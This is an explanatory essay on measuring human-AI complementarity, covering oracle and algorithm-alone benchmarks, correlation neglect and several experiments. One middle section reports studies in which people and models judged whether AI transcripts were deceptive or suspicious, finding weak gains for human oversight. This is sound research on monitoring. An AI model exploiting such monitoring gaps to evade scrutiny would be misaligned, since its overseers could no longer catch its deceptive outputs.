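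This comparison shows human error in more detail than the distance from perfect play would. Players who were short of time departed from the weaker program's choices more often and played worse. Departures were also more common when players were losing or decided quickly, but in those cases they were associated with better play. Strittmatter and colleagues suggest that experience and intuition let players see things that the program's limited search misses.

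The results also show why a bounded benchmark cannot replace the feasible optimum. People sometimes beat the bounded benchmark, so it isn't an upper limit. It also depends on how strong a program the researchers choose, and theorists have not agreed on what rationality means when thinking takes time and effort. Strittmatter and colleagues still needed a stronger player to judge whether a departure from the benchmark was good or bad.

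The usual reply is that an upper bound is not a standard for blaming people who fall short of it. A reader can learn from the −6.09 that the alerts are too sparse, even if no caretaker could calculate it.

The feasible optimum is easier to interpret when it is low than when it is high. If it is low, no training or incentive will get people past it, and only better information or better messages can help. If it is high and people fall far short, the cause may be carelessness, a confusing screen, or a calculation that no human could do. A designer who treats the whole gap as room for improvement may spend a long time pursuing gains that nobody can achieve.

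One way to narrow this down is to calculate several ceilings for agents with different handicaps. *Measure-Observe-Remeasure* (Nanayakkara, Kim and colleagues, 2024) did this for people analysing a private database. The system added noise to every answer to protect the individuals in the data, and participants had a limited budget for making answers more precise. The study compared them with rational agents that had different amounts of information and different strategies for allocating the budget. Participants' allocations captured over half of the gain available from allocating the budget well. They seemed to lose more by failing to read off and report the information they had obtained than by allocating the budget poorly, which suggests working on the display before teaching anyone to budget.

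### When information makes a person worse

A rational agent is never worse off with advice, because the agent knows how much of it is new, but a person who misjudges this can be. Amin and colleagues study one such mistake, *correlation neglect*, which is treating two sources as independent when they partly rest on the same evidence. For example, a doctor's judgment and the algorithm's advice may both draw on the same blood test. When they agree, a doctor who ignores the overlap becomes more confident than the evidence justifies.

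In their model, a person estimates an unknown quantity and loses the square of the error. *Precision* is one divided by the variance, so a more precise source has less noise. Let τ₀ be the precision of the prior belief, τH that of the person's own information and τA that of the algorithm's. The overlap λ is the share of the algorithm's clues that the person already has. The person knows all three precisions but assumes that there is no overlap. With T = τ₀ + τH + τA, the expected losses are:

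person alone = 1 / (τ₀ + τH)

algorithm alone = 1 / (τ₀ + τA)

person with correlation neglect = 1/T + 2λτA/T²

The term 1/T is what the loss would be if the sources were independent. The other term is the extra loss caused by the overlap, and it is zero when λ is zero.

The rational agent separates the new information in the algorithm's estimate from what the person already knows. The new information has precision n = (1 − λ)² / (1/τA − λ²/τH), and the agent's loss is 1 / (τ₀ + τH + n).

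To see the effect, suppose that all clues are equally informative, that a doctor has six of them, and that the prior belief is worth another six. Two thirds of the algorithm's clues are ones the doctor already has. Setting τ₀ and τH to 1, the formulas give these losses, where lower is better:

| Clues the algorithm uses | Clues shared with the doctor | Doctor alone | Algorithm alone | Rational agent with both | Doctor with correlation neglect |
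|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.483 | 0.507 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.455 | 0.481 |
| 9 | 6 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.449 |

The weakest algorithm's advice would reduce a rational agent's loss by 0.017, but the doctor's double counting adds 0.024 to the loss, so the doctor does slightly worse than with no advice. The middle algorithm adds enough new evidence to outweigh the mistake, and the assisted doctor does better than either the doctor or the algorithm alone. The strongest algorithm has all six of the doctor's clues and three more. A rational agent would adopt its estimate, but the doctor counts those six clues twice and does worse than the algorithm alone.

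Amin and colleagues calculate that if less than half of the algorithm's evidence overlaps with the person's, even a weak algorithm helps. If more than half overlaps, the algorithm helps only if τA exceeds (τ₀ + τH)(2λ − 1), which in this example means more than four clues. They also conclude that a strong enough algorithm will eventually do better alone than with a person who never learns to correct for the overlap.

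These results come from a model, not an experiment. Earlier experiments by other researchers support the assumption that people neglect correlation, but the doctor in the model makes no other mistakes and knows exactly how reliable each source is. Real people may also distrust the algorithm or stop paying attention, which would move the thresholds.

Amin and colleagues recommend training algorithms to predict what people miss, and the model suggests this could help. Suppose the weakest algorithm in the table reported only the one clue that the doctor lacks. The doctor's assumption of independence would then be true, and the loss would fall to 0.462, below even the rational agent's 0.483 with the original message. The rational agent can't match 0.462 because the doctor in the model remembers only the average of the six clues, which isn't enough to fully remove the two shared clues from the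 algorithm's estimate. To build such an algorithm, the designer would have to know which clue the doctor was missing.

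## Case-by-case oracles and why they overstate what is attainable

Many studies of people working with AI report a ceiling based on a *case-by-case oracle*, which counts a case as correct if either the human or the algorithm got it right. Someone could get this score by looking up the right answer and then picking whichever of the two matched it, but a rational agent has to decide before learning the right answer.

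The rational agent in the framework for measuring reliance also has to submit one of the two answers, but chooses from the signals alone. The oracle chooses with the state θ in view. With H for the human's answer, A for the algorithm's and S for the payoff, as before, its score is:

case-by-case oracle = E[max of S(H, θ) and S(A, θ)]

This is never below that rational agent's score, because the oracle takes the better answer in every single case.

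### A coin as the algorithm's partner

Suppose an algorithm answers questions with two options and is right 68.9% of the time, whichever option it names. Its partner tosses a fair coin. On average, 1,000 questions turn out like this:

| | Coin right | Coin wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm right | 344.5 | 344.5 |
| Algorithm wrong | 155.5 | 155.5 |

The oracle counts every cell except the last as correct, so its score is about 84.5%. But the coin and the algorithm disagree on 500 questions, and the algorithm is right on 344.5 of them, again 68.9%. A disagreement therefore gives a rational agent no reason to doubt the algorithm. If the algorithm already makes the best use of its information, the feasible optimum, which is the most a rational agent could score with its help, stays at 68.9%. The oracle gains the other 15.6 points by knowing afterwards which of the two was right. An oracle choosing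 among ten coins, with no algorithm, would score 99.9%.

A formula in Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, shows where these points come from. The *opportunity* is the share of cases in which the human is right and the AI is wrong, and the oracle's score is the AI's accuracy plus the opportunity:

opportunity = human accuracy × AI error rate − covariance of their errors

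The covariance is positive when the two make mistakes on the same cases more often than they would by chance. For the coin it is zero, so the opportunity is 0.5 × 0.311, or 15.6%. A partner can raise the oracle score just by making independent mistakes, as a coin does.

The oracle score can also be lower than the feasible optimum. In the hiring game, the best algorithm alone and a rational player who sees only the role are both wrong about only two applicants, the Sales applicants of type E. The oracle score is therefore 23 of 25, or 92%, while the feasible optimum is 96%. In the example of the 100 patients, the oracle score is only 80%, although a rational doctor could get all 100 right.

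The oracle is an upper limit only for *routing*, which means sending each case to the human or the algorithm and submitting that party's answer. Even routing may have no way to reach that limit.

### How much of the gap routing has closed

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) studied routing as a way to oversee AI systems. They took questions from existing test sets on specialist knowledge, fact-finding and long texts, and added transcripts, some deceptive, that other researchers had shared privately. For each transcript, the question was whether the AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each question 20 times, and the researchers used its most frequent answer. About 420 people recruited through Prolific answered the same questions, and the researchers took the majority vote of the three to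 five people who answered each one. The people and the model also stated their confidence. The researchers used 40% of the questions to work out when to prefer the human answer, and tested the resulting rules on the other 952.

People were right on 49.9% of the test questions and the AI on 68.9%. On 8.9% of the questions, the people were right and the AI was wrong, so an oracle that always chose correctly between them would score 77.8%. The best routing rule scored 69.3%. It got four more questions right than the AI alone and closed less than 5% of the gap between the AI and the oracle.

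Even those four are doubtful. Xu and colleagues reported whichever of several rules had the best test score, and they estimate that the study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting a gain this small. They also tried helping people with the questions the AI was least confident about, either by showing them the AI's two likeliest answers or by splitting the question into subtasks. Neither raised the best overall score above 69.3%.

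If every question had offered two options, a coin would have raised the oracle score by 15.6 points. The people raised it by 8.9. They clearly knew something, since many questions had more than two options or none, but they tended to fail on the same questions as the AI.

Shi and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the earlier study, chose tasks closer to AI safety, such as judging whether an AI's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. Some people worked alone, some saw three candidate answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and some worked through subtasks that Google's Gemini 3 Flash had mostly filled in. Three people answered each question in each condition, and the study scored their most common answer.

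| | Mixed tasks | AI safety tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | 952 | 3,163 |
| People without assistance | 49.9% | 64.6% |
| AI alone | 68.9% | 67.0% |
| Best routing result | 69.3% | 68.0% |
| Case-by-case oracle | 77.8% | 79.1% |
| Share of the gap from AI alone to oracle closed | under 5% | under 8% |

The figures for the safety tasks pair Sonnet with unassisted people, the pairing that gave the best result. The gain over Sonnet is larger than chance would easily explain, but 68.0% is again the best of many attempts. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human–AI pairing. Even with the best routing rule for each, the average score was 0.3 points below that of the better source alone. With hindsight, one could also have reached about 68% by following people on the household-robot tasks and Sonnet on everything else.

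### Why the rest may not have been available

The household-robot tasks show how much of a gap can depend on hindsight. On those that named specific objects and actions, people and Sonnet disagreed 66 times:

| | Instruction was unsafe | Instruction was safe |
|---|---|---|
| People refused, Sonnet accepted | 48 | 15 |
| People accepted, Sonnet refused | 2 | 1 |

A rational agent who sees only the two answers should refuse in both situations. Refusing is right in 50 of the 66 disagreements, one more than the agent would get right by always following the people. The oracle is right in all 66 because it separates the 15 safe instructions in the top row from the 48 unsafe ones.

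To do better than 50, a router needs some further sign of who is right, such as the AI's confidence. On the deception tasks, Xu and colleagues found that the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. Recalibrating the confidence scores cannot help there, because it changes the numbers without separating right answers from wrong ones. Confidence was more informative in the later study, where a randomly chosen correct answer from Sonnet had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one about 73% of the time. The routers still could not find many of the errors.

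The small gains do not prove that the rest of the gap to the oracle was unattainable. In one test of cultural knowledge, people and Sonnet marked each of several proposed answers as true or false. When Sonnet marked more than one answer true, people were right in 96 disagreements and Sonnet in 23. When it marked exactly one true, Sonnet was right in 133 and people in 20. Following people when Sonnet marked more than one answer true, and Sonnet otherwise, would settle 229 of these 272 disagreements correctly, compared with 156 for Sonnet alone. This rule would close 63% of the gap to the oracle on these questions.

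Shi and colleagues noticed this pattern in the test results, so it needs checking on new data. It also reflects a quirk of the test, since 93% of the questions have exactly one true answer. A designer might get part of the same gain by telling Sonnet that most questions have exactly one true answer.

Patterns like this may not carry over to other tasks. Xu and colleagues had noticed that people did better than the AI on facts they could look up in one step and on attempts at social manipulation, but worse on chains of facts and technical threats. Shi and colleagues turned such observations into instructions for a language model that decided who should answer each question. On average, this approach scored about one point below the AI alone, a difference that could be chance, and 15 points below the oracle. Their experiment used a different AI from the earlier study, so it is only a rough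 test of the original observations.

Assistance can also shrink the gap to the oracle without improving decisions, by leading people to repeat the algorithm's mistakes. When Sonnet was wrong, people working alone were right 36.7% of the time, but people who saw Sonnet's candidate answers were right only 20.6% of the time. Overall accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, because people who saw the answers did better when Sonnet was right. But the opportunity fell from 12.7% of questions to about 7%. Shi and colleagues cannot show that people were randomly assigned to the conditions, so differences between the groups may explain part of the drop.

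### The best agent overall or the best answer on each case

Some researchers use the oracle as the standard for complementarity. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) compares two yardsticks. Under the *aggregate* yardstick, a team has to beat whichever member does better on average. Under the *pointwise* yardstick, it has to beat the average score of an oracle that picks the better prediction on each case.

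The two can disagree completely. In this example the numbers are losses, so lower is better:

| | Human | Algorithm | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Case 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The team's average loss is half that of either member, so it achieves complementarity by the aggregate yardstick. It fails by the pointwise yardstick, because a perfect prediction was available in each case and the team didn't use it. If the team had picked the perfect prediction each time, it would have beaten the aggregate yardstick by 2 but only equalled the pointwise one. The two yardsticks agree only if one member is at least as good as the other on every case.

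Ferrario recommends the pointwise yardstick where individual errors matter, as in medical diagnosis, court decisions and the monitoring of safety-critical systems. A hospital could lower its average error by combining doctors with an algorithm, yet still override a correct reading of a scan for some of its sickest patients. Those missed chances to use a right answer would be visible on the pointwise yardstick but hidden by the improved average on the aggregate one. Ferrario accepts that the aggregate yardstick may be enough for large numbers of low-stakes decisions, where the alternative is to rely on one source for all of them.

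This is a good reason to review the cases in which a team rejected a correct answer, but a weaker reason to require teams to meet the pointwise yardstick, because even ideal use of the information can fall short of it. Adding a coin to a team raises the standard but gives the team no useful information. If some errors are far worse than others, the evaluator can give them larger penalties in the payoff. The rational agent will then take more care to avoid them, but it still won't know the answer in advance.

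Ferrario proves that a team that always submits one of its members' predictions can never beat the pointwise yardstick, because the most it can do is pick the best prediction every time. A team that blends predictions can beat it on some tasks but not others. For example, if the human estimates a quantity as 8, the algorithm estimates 12 and the truth is 10, their average is better than either estimate.

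Averaging does not work this way for the probability of a yes-or-no event. If one member's estimate is 60% and the other's is 80%, any average lies between them. The 80% is at least as close to the truth as the average if the event happens, and the 60% is if it does not. Ferrario shows that the average therefore cannot beat the pointwise yardstick under most standard ways of scoring probabilities.

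A team can escape this limit by giving a probability outside the range of its members' predictions, which is often rational. Suppose yes and no are equally likely beforehand, and two independent sources each favour the right answer 70% of the time. When both favour yes, the chance of yes is about 84%. A rational agent reports this figure, or 50% when the sources disagree. Its average squared error is 0.18, better than the 0.21 of either source alone. The agent has made the best possible use of both sources and achieved complementarity in the ordinary sense, but it fails the pointwise test, which requires an average below 0.13.

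### A formula for the best possible team

A more ambitious approach is to calculate from a few numbers what a team could achieve. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026; not the Guo and Wu behind the reliance framework) considers every rule that combines the two parties' answers and stated confidence. Its results do not cover discussions in which people and AI arrive at new answers together.

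In their model, each question has two options and each party receives a noisy signal about the right one. The signal is normally distributed, with a mean that depends on which option is right and a spread that is the same for both. A party's *sensitivity*, d, is the distance between the two means divided by the spread. Confidence is a function of the signal, so a party with high sensitivity tends to be more confident when it is right.

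Guo, Wu and Yiu state that a team can beat its better member if and only if the correlation between the two parties' errors is below a threshold. For equally accurate parties not much better than chance, the threshold is roughly their accuracy. Under their impossibility theorem, no rule of the kind they consider helps once the correlation reaches the threshold. With K options instead of two, they divide the threshold by √(K − 1). They also derive bounds under which the possible gain grows with the difference in sensitivity between the parties.

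Their formula for the accuracy of the best team is simplest when the parties' errors are independent:

best team accuracy = accuracy of the better party + its error rate × Φ(d/√2)

Here d is the lower of the two sensitivities, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. A coin has a sensitivity of zero, and Φ(0) is one half. The formula gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%, for two coins, and 84.5% for the 68.9% algorithm and a coin. No rule that uses only the answers and the confidence can reach these oracle scores.

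The formula also overstates what two judges slightly better than a coin can achieve together. Two independent judges with a sensitivity of 0.1 are each right 52% of the time. Under the model's own assumptions, the best way to combine their signals is right 52.8% of the time, but the formula gives 77%. Guo, Wu and Yiu warn that their threshold is only approximate for accurate or very unequal parties, but these judges are equal and close to chance, where it should work best.

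Guo, Wu and Yiu report a correlation of 0.94 between predicted and observed team accuracy on a dataset of people and AI models labelling images. Their model may be useful for comparing similar teams, but this correlation does not make the formula a valid upper limit on accuracy for a team with a poorly informed member.

The impossibility theorem also seems too strong. Suppose two parties are equally sensitive and their signals are jointly normal, the natural way to extend the model to correlated errors. Each party's confidence reveals its signal, so a rule can average the two signals. The average is less noisy than either signal unless their noise is identical, so the team is at least slightly more accurate than either member. The gain shrinks as the correlation rises but does not disappear at the threshold.

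## The best algorithm acting alone

The algorithm-alone benchmark is the best score an organisation could get by letting the algorithm decide every case.

### Acting when it is expected to help

Suppose the choice is between acting (1) and not acting (0). As before, X is the algorithm's information, θ is the unknown state and S(a, θ) is the payoff of action a. For a case with information x, the expected effect of acting is

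τ(x) = E[S(1, θ) − S(0, θ) given X = x]

The best rule acts when τ(x) is zero or more and does nothing when it is negative. McLaughlin and Spiess call this rule the "automation benchmark". Its expected payoff, in a form that also covers more than two actions, is

algorithm-alone benchmark = E[max over a of E[S(a, θ) given X]]

In the parking lot example, the expected effect of salting is 100p − 10(1 − p), which is positive when p is above 1/11, the threshold found earlier.

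The rule depends on the effect of acting, which is different from a risk. Salt doesn't change the weather, so a program that decides whether to salt needs only the chance of frost. But a training scheme for jobseekers is meant to change what happens to them, and the people most likely to stay unemployed may be the ones it helps least. A program that predicts unemployment perfectly could therefore still pick the wrong people.

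### Four scores under one name

When a study reports a score for "AI alone", it may mean any of these:

- the best possible rule, which is the algorithm-alone benchmark;
- the best rule that someone could learn from the available data;
- the deployed system, with whatever version and settings the organisation uses;
- the displayed advice followed to the letter, which is the result if people did exactly what the screen recommended.

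All four coincide in the Predictive arm of the hiring game, where the designers knew the whole applicant pool and displayed the best rule's decisions. In other settings they can differ widely. Suppose a factory uses a sensor to decide which of 1,000 machine parts to replace, and replacing a good part costs as much as keeping a bad one.

| Sensor reading | Parts | Share that are faulty |
|---|---|---|
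| Low | 400 | 10% |
| Fairly low | 250 | 30% |
| Fairly high | 250 | 60% |
| High | 100 | 90% |

The best possible rule replaces parts with a high or fairly high reading and gets 775 right. The factory's old records combine the two middle readings as "medium", and 45% of medium parts are faulty. The best rule learnable from these records therefore does not replace medium parts, and it gets 725 right.

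The factory actually runs a system that its maker tuned for another plant. It replaces every part whose reading is above low and gets 675 right. The screen shows a warning only for the two middle readings, because the maker assumed that mechanics would replace parts with a high reading anyway. Someone who replaced only the parts with a warning would get 595 right.

The mechanics see the same sensor readings and know nothing else about the parts. They replace every part with a high or fairly high reading, and 35% of those with a fairly low one. On average, they make 740 correct decisions, or 74%.

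| Meaning of "AI alone" | Its score | Apparent contribution of the mechanics |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible rule | 77.5% | −3.5 points |
| Best rule learnable from the old records | 72.5% | +1.5 points |
| Deployed system | 67.5% | +6.5 points |
| Displayed advice followed to the letter | 59.5% | +14.5 points |

The mechanics look valuable in three of the four comparisons, although they have no information that the sensor lacks. They partly make up for a badly chosen setting. An engineer who knew the four fault rates could fix the problem completely by changing the setting.

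A manager considering whether to let the current system run by itself should use that system's score as the benchmark. Someone asking whether people contribute anything that software could not should use the best possible rule's score. Outside artificial experiments, nobody knows that score exactly, and the best rule learned from data is usually the closest available substitute. The learned rule's true score can't exceed the best possible rule's, so beating the learned rule doesn't prove that people contributed information of their own.

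The choice of model matters in the same way. On one of Shi and colleagues' datasets, which has 717 questions, Gemini scored 48.8% alone and Sonnet 53.4%. The best way of routing questions between Sonnet and people who had seen its candidate answers also scored 53.4%, so involving people did not improve on Sonnet alone. An evaluator who took Gemini as "the AI" would have reported a gain of 4.6 points.

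Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues' *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) attributes a team's possible advantage to differences in the partners' information or abilities. Only a difference in information can raise a team's score above that of the best possible rule, because that rule already makes perfect use of the information available to the algorithm. A difference in abilities can raise the team's score above the other three scores, but a better algorithm could remove that advantage.

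### Removing one partner at a time

Comparing assisted people with the algorithm alone shows whether the people add value, because it shows what would change if the organisation removed them. Comparing assisted people with unaided people does the same for the algorithm. Complementarity requires the team to beat both, since otherwise either the people or the algorithm would do at least as well alone.

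The human-alone score has to come from people who decide similar cases under similar conditions, ideally after random assignment. An evaluator who knows the right answers can calculate the algorithm's score afterwards from the same cases. In courts and hospitals, the right answers are often unknown because nobody sees what would have happened under the other decision. Kosuke Imai and co-authors faced this problem in their study of judges who saw a risk score.

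### What the pooled studies found

Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues reviewed the early literature in *Human-AI Complementarity in Hybrid Intelligence Systems* (2021). According to McLaughlin and Spiess, the review identified 53 articles that reported scores for people alone, the algorithm alone and people assisted by the algorithm. Assisted people did best in only 16 of them. If all three were equally good and differed only by chance, each would come first in about 18. The count shows no general advantage for assisted people, but it doesn't measure how large the differences were.

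*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a preregistered meta-analysis of 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports the size of each difference as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples.

On average, combinations of humans and AI scored 0.64 standard deviations above humans alone but 0.23 below the better of the two partners alone. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average combination would be at about the 74th percentile of unaided people's scores, but only the 41st percentile of the better partner's scores.

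The losses were concentrated in tasks where people made decisions, while combinations tended to gain in tasks where people created content. MIT Sloan, summarizing the findings, also singles out creation tasks that use generative AI as promising. Combinations typically beat both the humans and the AI when the humans were better alone, but typically did worse than the AI when the AI was better. One plausible reason is that the human usually makes the final decision. A skilled person can reject a weak algorithm's bad advice, but when the algorithm is stronger, each unjustified override lowers the score.

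Picking the better partner after seeing the results makes the comparison slightly too hard. If the two are equally good and a study has 50 independent scores for each, the higher average will be about 0.08 standard deviations too high by chance. In studies of that size, this could explain part of the 0.23 but not most. The problem disappears when one partner is clearly better.

These results are dated. Most of the systems were traditional classifiers and similar tools, and even within the meta-analysis, the 2022–23 studies showed no clear overall loss or gain. The experiments also covered a narrow range of ways for people and AI to work together. In the supplement to *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, only 4 of the 370 comparisons come from teams with a division of labour fixed in advance.

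*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a self-updating successor to that meta-analysis, adds newer studies and finds much the same pattern. Combinations do 0.53 standard deviations better than humans alone and 0.35 worse than the better partner. The confidence interval for the loss, 0.18 to 0.52, includes the earlier estimate of 0.23, so the larger figure isn't good evidence of a decline. Nearly all the variation between results comes from differences between the studies rather than sampling error, so the average is a poor guide to any particular team.

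The new analysis has 1,955 comparisons with humans alone, but only 171 of them also include a score for the AI alone. The other comparisons, more than nine in ten, can show whether the AI helped the people but not whether the people improved on the AI.

### Two experiments in which people improved on the AI

Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues recruited 1,600 people to play a game about a forest fire in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025). The forest is a grid of 100 tiles. On each turn the player puts out one burning tile, and the others may spread the fire to their neighbours. A neural network rates the burning tiles, and the system lets the player choose only among the best-rated ones.

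A setting called ε controls how far below the top rating a tile can be and still be available. The player can choose any burning tile when ε is 1, but almost only the network's top-rated tile when ε is 0, so in effect the network decides. With the best setting, about 0.1, players did 29.65% better on average than people who chose freely and 2.31% better than the network alone. The score counts the tiles that catch fire, so the gain over the network is at most about two tiles per game.

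The range of settings includes each partner acting alone, so the best setting can't be worse than either, apart from sampling error. The experiment found that a setting in between was better than both. Straitouri and colleagues chose the best of dozens of settings using the same games they used to measure its gain, so a repeat would probably show a slightly smaller gain, although several neighbouring settings also beat the network.

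The network's input was the state of the game. If that included everything on the player's screen, the best possible rule using that input would do at least as well as any player, and the players must have gained by correcting the network's mistakes. Straitouri and colleagues note that always taking the top-rated action is likely to be a poor policy when an AI has only an incomplete description of the situation. The 2.31% gain is over one trained network, and a better network might remove it.

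Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, asked 69 people in a classroom to order stock for a shop. Each person could play three games based on real clothing sales, with a different kind of help in each. In one, players got advice from a standard ordering formula. In another, they also saw the recommendation and reasoning of a language model that had already seen the formula's advice. In the third, the language model placed the orders, and players could give it guidance every four periods. The score was profit as a share of what the shop would have earned by meeting all demand with no leftover stock.

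| Who places the orders | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Person with the formula's advice | 0.466 |
| Language model with the formula's advice | 0.482 |
| Person with advice from both | 0.534 |
| Language model with the formula's advice and a person's guidance | 0.464 |

To test for complementarity, Baek and colleagues compared people advised by both the formula and the language model with whichever alternative did better in each game, people with the formula or the language model with the formula. The better alternative averaged 0.484, and people with both sources of advice scored about 10% higher. There was no such gain when the model placed the orders and people only guided it, so whether a person adds value can evidently depend on their role, even with the same model.

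The "human alone" players in this comparison had the formula's advice, so the experiment measures what the language model adds for people who already have a tool. The AI line also shows only one way of combining the model with the formula. Baek and colleagues tested another in larger trials without people, where the model forecast demand and the formula set the order. It did slightly better on real sales data when delivery times were predictable (0.537 against 0.525).

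People helped partly by noticing lost deliveries. In one game some orders never arrived, but the formula kept counting them as stock on its way. The language model didn't always account for this and ordered too little, so people raised the order. They also adjusted for the seasons. Baek and colleagues conclude that people improve on the model through the same kind of reasoning that lets the model improve on the formula. The gain therefore comes more from people's ability than from extra information, and a more careful model might catch the same problems.

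A gain in the average can also arise without anyone doing better than both alternatives. If weak players copied the AI and strong players ignored it, each would equal the better of their own score and the AI's, and the group's average could still beat both lines. Baek and colleagues tried to rule this out. Let a be the better of a person's own score and the AI's, and let b be the same person's score with the AI's help. They could not observe both for one person, but they proved that

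share of people with b > a ≥ max over t of [share with a ≤ t − share with b ≤ t]

Suppose *a* is at or below some level for 70% of people, but *b* is at or below it for only 40%. Then at least 30% of people must have *a* at or below that level and *b* above it. With the data from the three games, the formula gives minimum shares of 60.5%, 30.2% and 35.9%.

These shares include people who were merely lucky. In the second game, 70% of the players with only the formula scored no higher than the AI. If assisted players had scattered evenly around the AI's score, half of them would have beaten it, and the formula would still have given at least 20%. Luck is less likely to produce an average gain per person, which was clearly above zero only in the first game and slightly negative in the second.

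### A stronger model raises the line

In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who talked with a language model answered difficult questions better than people alone or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts in *Confirmation Bias* (2026). On a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge, people did best when they answered without consulting the model. Conversations that led to a right answer averaged 4.5 human messages, compared with 5.6 for those that led to a wrong one.

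Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. This strategy does better than either the person or the model alone, even if nobody recognises a bad argument from the model. The evidence for it is indirect, since hard questions would also produce longer conversations and more errors, and they claim only that the strategy likely contributed to the gains. The transcripts from the study's other task, about stories too long to read in the time allowed, showed no such pattern.

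Suppose a person knows the answers to a share k of the questions and recognises which ones they are. If the model is right on a share m of the questions, and equally often on those the person knows, the strategy scores

k + (1 − k)m

The gain over the model is k(1 − m). For a person who knows 30% of the answers and otherwise guesses among four options, the scores are:

| Model alone | Person alone | Answer if known, otherwise accept the model's answer | Gain over the better partner |
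|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 47.5% | 72% | 12 points |
| 90% | 47.5% | 93% | 3 points |
| 99% | 47.5% | 99.3% | 0.3 points |

The person's knowledge is the same in every row, but it adds less and less to the model's. The remaining errors are all on questions whose answers the person doesn't know, so the strategy doesn't help find them. A gain measured with one model may not carry over to its successor.

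Recchia and colleagues ran an experiment with questions on law, surgery and an invented language called Lojban. Few participants could answer them unaided. The model, an early version of GPT-3.5, was right 75% of the time. People who could talk with it were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model alone. When they also saw the model's arguments for both possible answers, they were right 73% of the time, and the difference from the model's 75% could be due to chance.

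In a larger experiment, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 such questions over several weeks. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. GPT-4 was again right on 75% of the questions. One group of freelancers also received research suggestions from the model. That group was right 73% of the time, and the other group 74%.

Participants would have scored just as well by accepting every answer unread. The research made them more confident in the model's wrong answers. Many wrote that they had found nothing to contradict the model and took this as support for it. These models are old and the participants weren't experts, so the figures are weak evidence about how specialists would do with current systems.

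### When a human has to decide anyway

The algorithm-alone benchmark may seem irrelevant where the law or professional rules require a human decision. Research on complementarity often starts from such settings and excludes full automation because a person remains accountable for the result. A hospital that can't let a program make the diagnosis might reasonably ask only whether the program helps its doctors.

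The comparison is still useful there, because it shows how much accuracy is lost by requiring a person to be in charge. In the experiment where people talked with GPT-3.5, keeping a person in charge meant six fewer correct answers in every hundred. Accountability may justify that loss, but whoever imposes the requirement ought to know how large it is. The figure also gives designers a target, since a better screen or better training may recover some of the lost accuracy without removing anyone.

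In *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, the economist Ruqing Xu (2024) uses a theoretical model to show when requiring human involvement makes decisions worse. In one example, a child protection service uses an algorithm to rate the risk in each report, and a social worker may know more about the family. The worker also finds investigations burdensome, and so requires a higher risk than the service does before starting one.

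Suppose the service gains 7 from investigating when a child is in danger and loses 3 when the child is not. It should investigate when the risk is at least 30%, but the worker does so only when it is at least 60%. If the algorithm estimates the risk at 50%, each investigation gains the service 2 on average.

When the worker decides instead, the payoff depends on how much the worker's own information changes the risk. If it raises the risk to 80% in half of these cases and lowers it to 20% in the rest, the worker investigates only the first half, and the service would agree with both choices. The average payoff rises to 2.5, so the human adds 0.5 per case. If the worker's information only moves the risk to 55% or 45%, the worker never investigates and the payoff falls to zero, so requiring a human decision lowers the average payoff by 2 per case.

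In Xu's model, handing the decision to the worker helps only when the worker's information could lead to either action and the organisation would agree with both. Giving the worker better information can even lower the average payoff. If the algorithm puts the risk at 70% and the worker knows nothing more, the worker investigates and the average payoff is 4. If the worker can tell the 90% cases from the 50% cases, the worker drops the 50% cases and the average payoff falls to 3.

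The measured loss from keeping a human involved, compared with using the best algorithm alone, depends on the cases evaluated. An evaluation on ordinary cases omits rare failures that a human might have stopped. It also omits any benefits left out of the payoff, such as a patient's ability to question the person who made the decision. An organisation that values these things can add them to the payoff or weigh them against the measured loss.

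### Complementarity as evidence of reliability

*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, a January 2026 paper by three philosophers of science and technology, questions whether researchers should treat complementarity, where a human and an algorithm together outperform either alone, as the goal. The paper raises four objections. The concept lacks a clear theory of how human and machine contributions combine. It can be measured only once the right answers are known, so a doctor can't use it to decide whether to trust the program about the next patient. It compares only accuracy. It also ignores both the size of a gain and the effort it took.

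The third objection covers two separate problems. A team that is right 50% of the time achieves complementarity if its members score 40% and 45% alone, though nobody should rely on it. An overall gain can also hide harm to a smaller group:

| | Algorithm alone | Assisted doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 900 patients in the larger group | 90% | 92% |
| 100 patients in the smaller group | 80% | 70% |
| All patients | 89% | 89.8% |

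If the doctors alone score below 89%, this team achieves complementarity, but patients in the smaller group would be better off with the algorithm.

Ignoring the time people spend can be just as misleading. The freelancers who checked GPT-4's answers spent about 16 hours each on research, or roughly 1,700 hours in total. If they had answered just one more question in a hundred correctly than the model did, a yes-or-no test would have recorded a success. The three authors recommend aiming for "efficient complementarity", in which the gain justifies the time and attention it requires.

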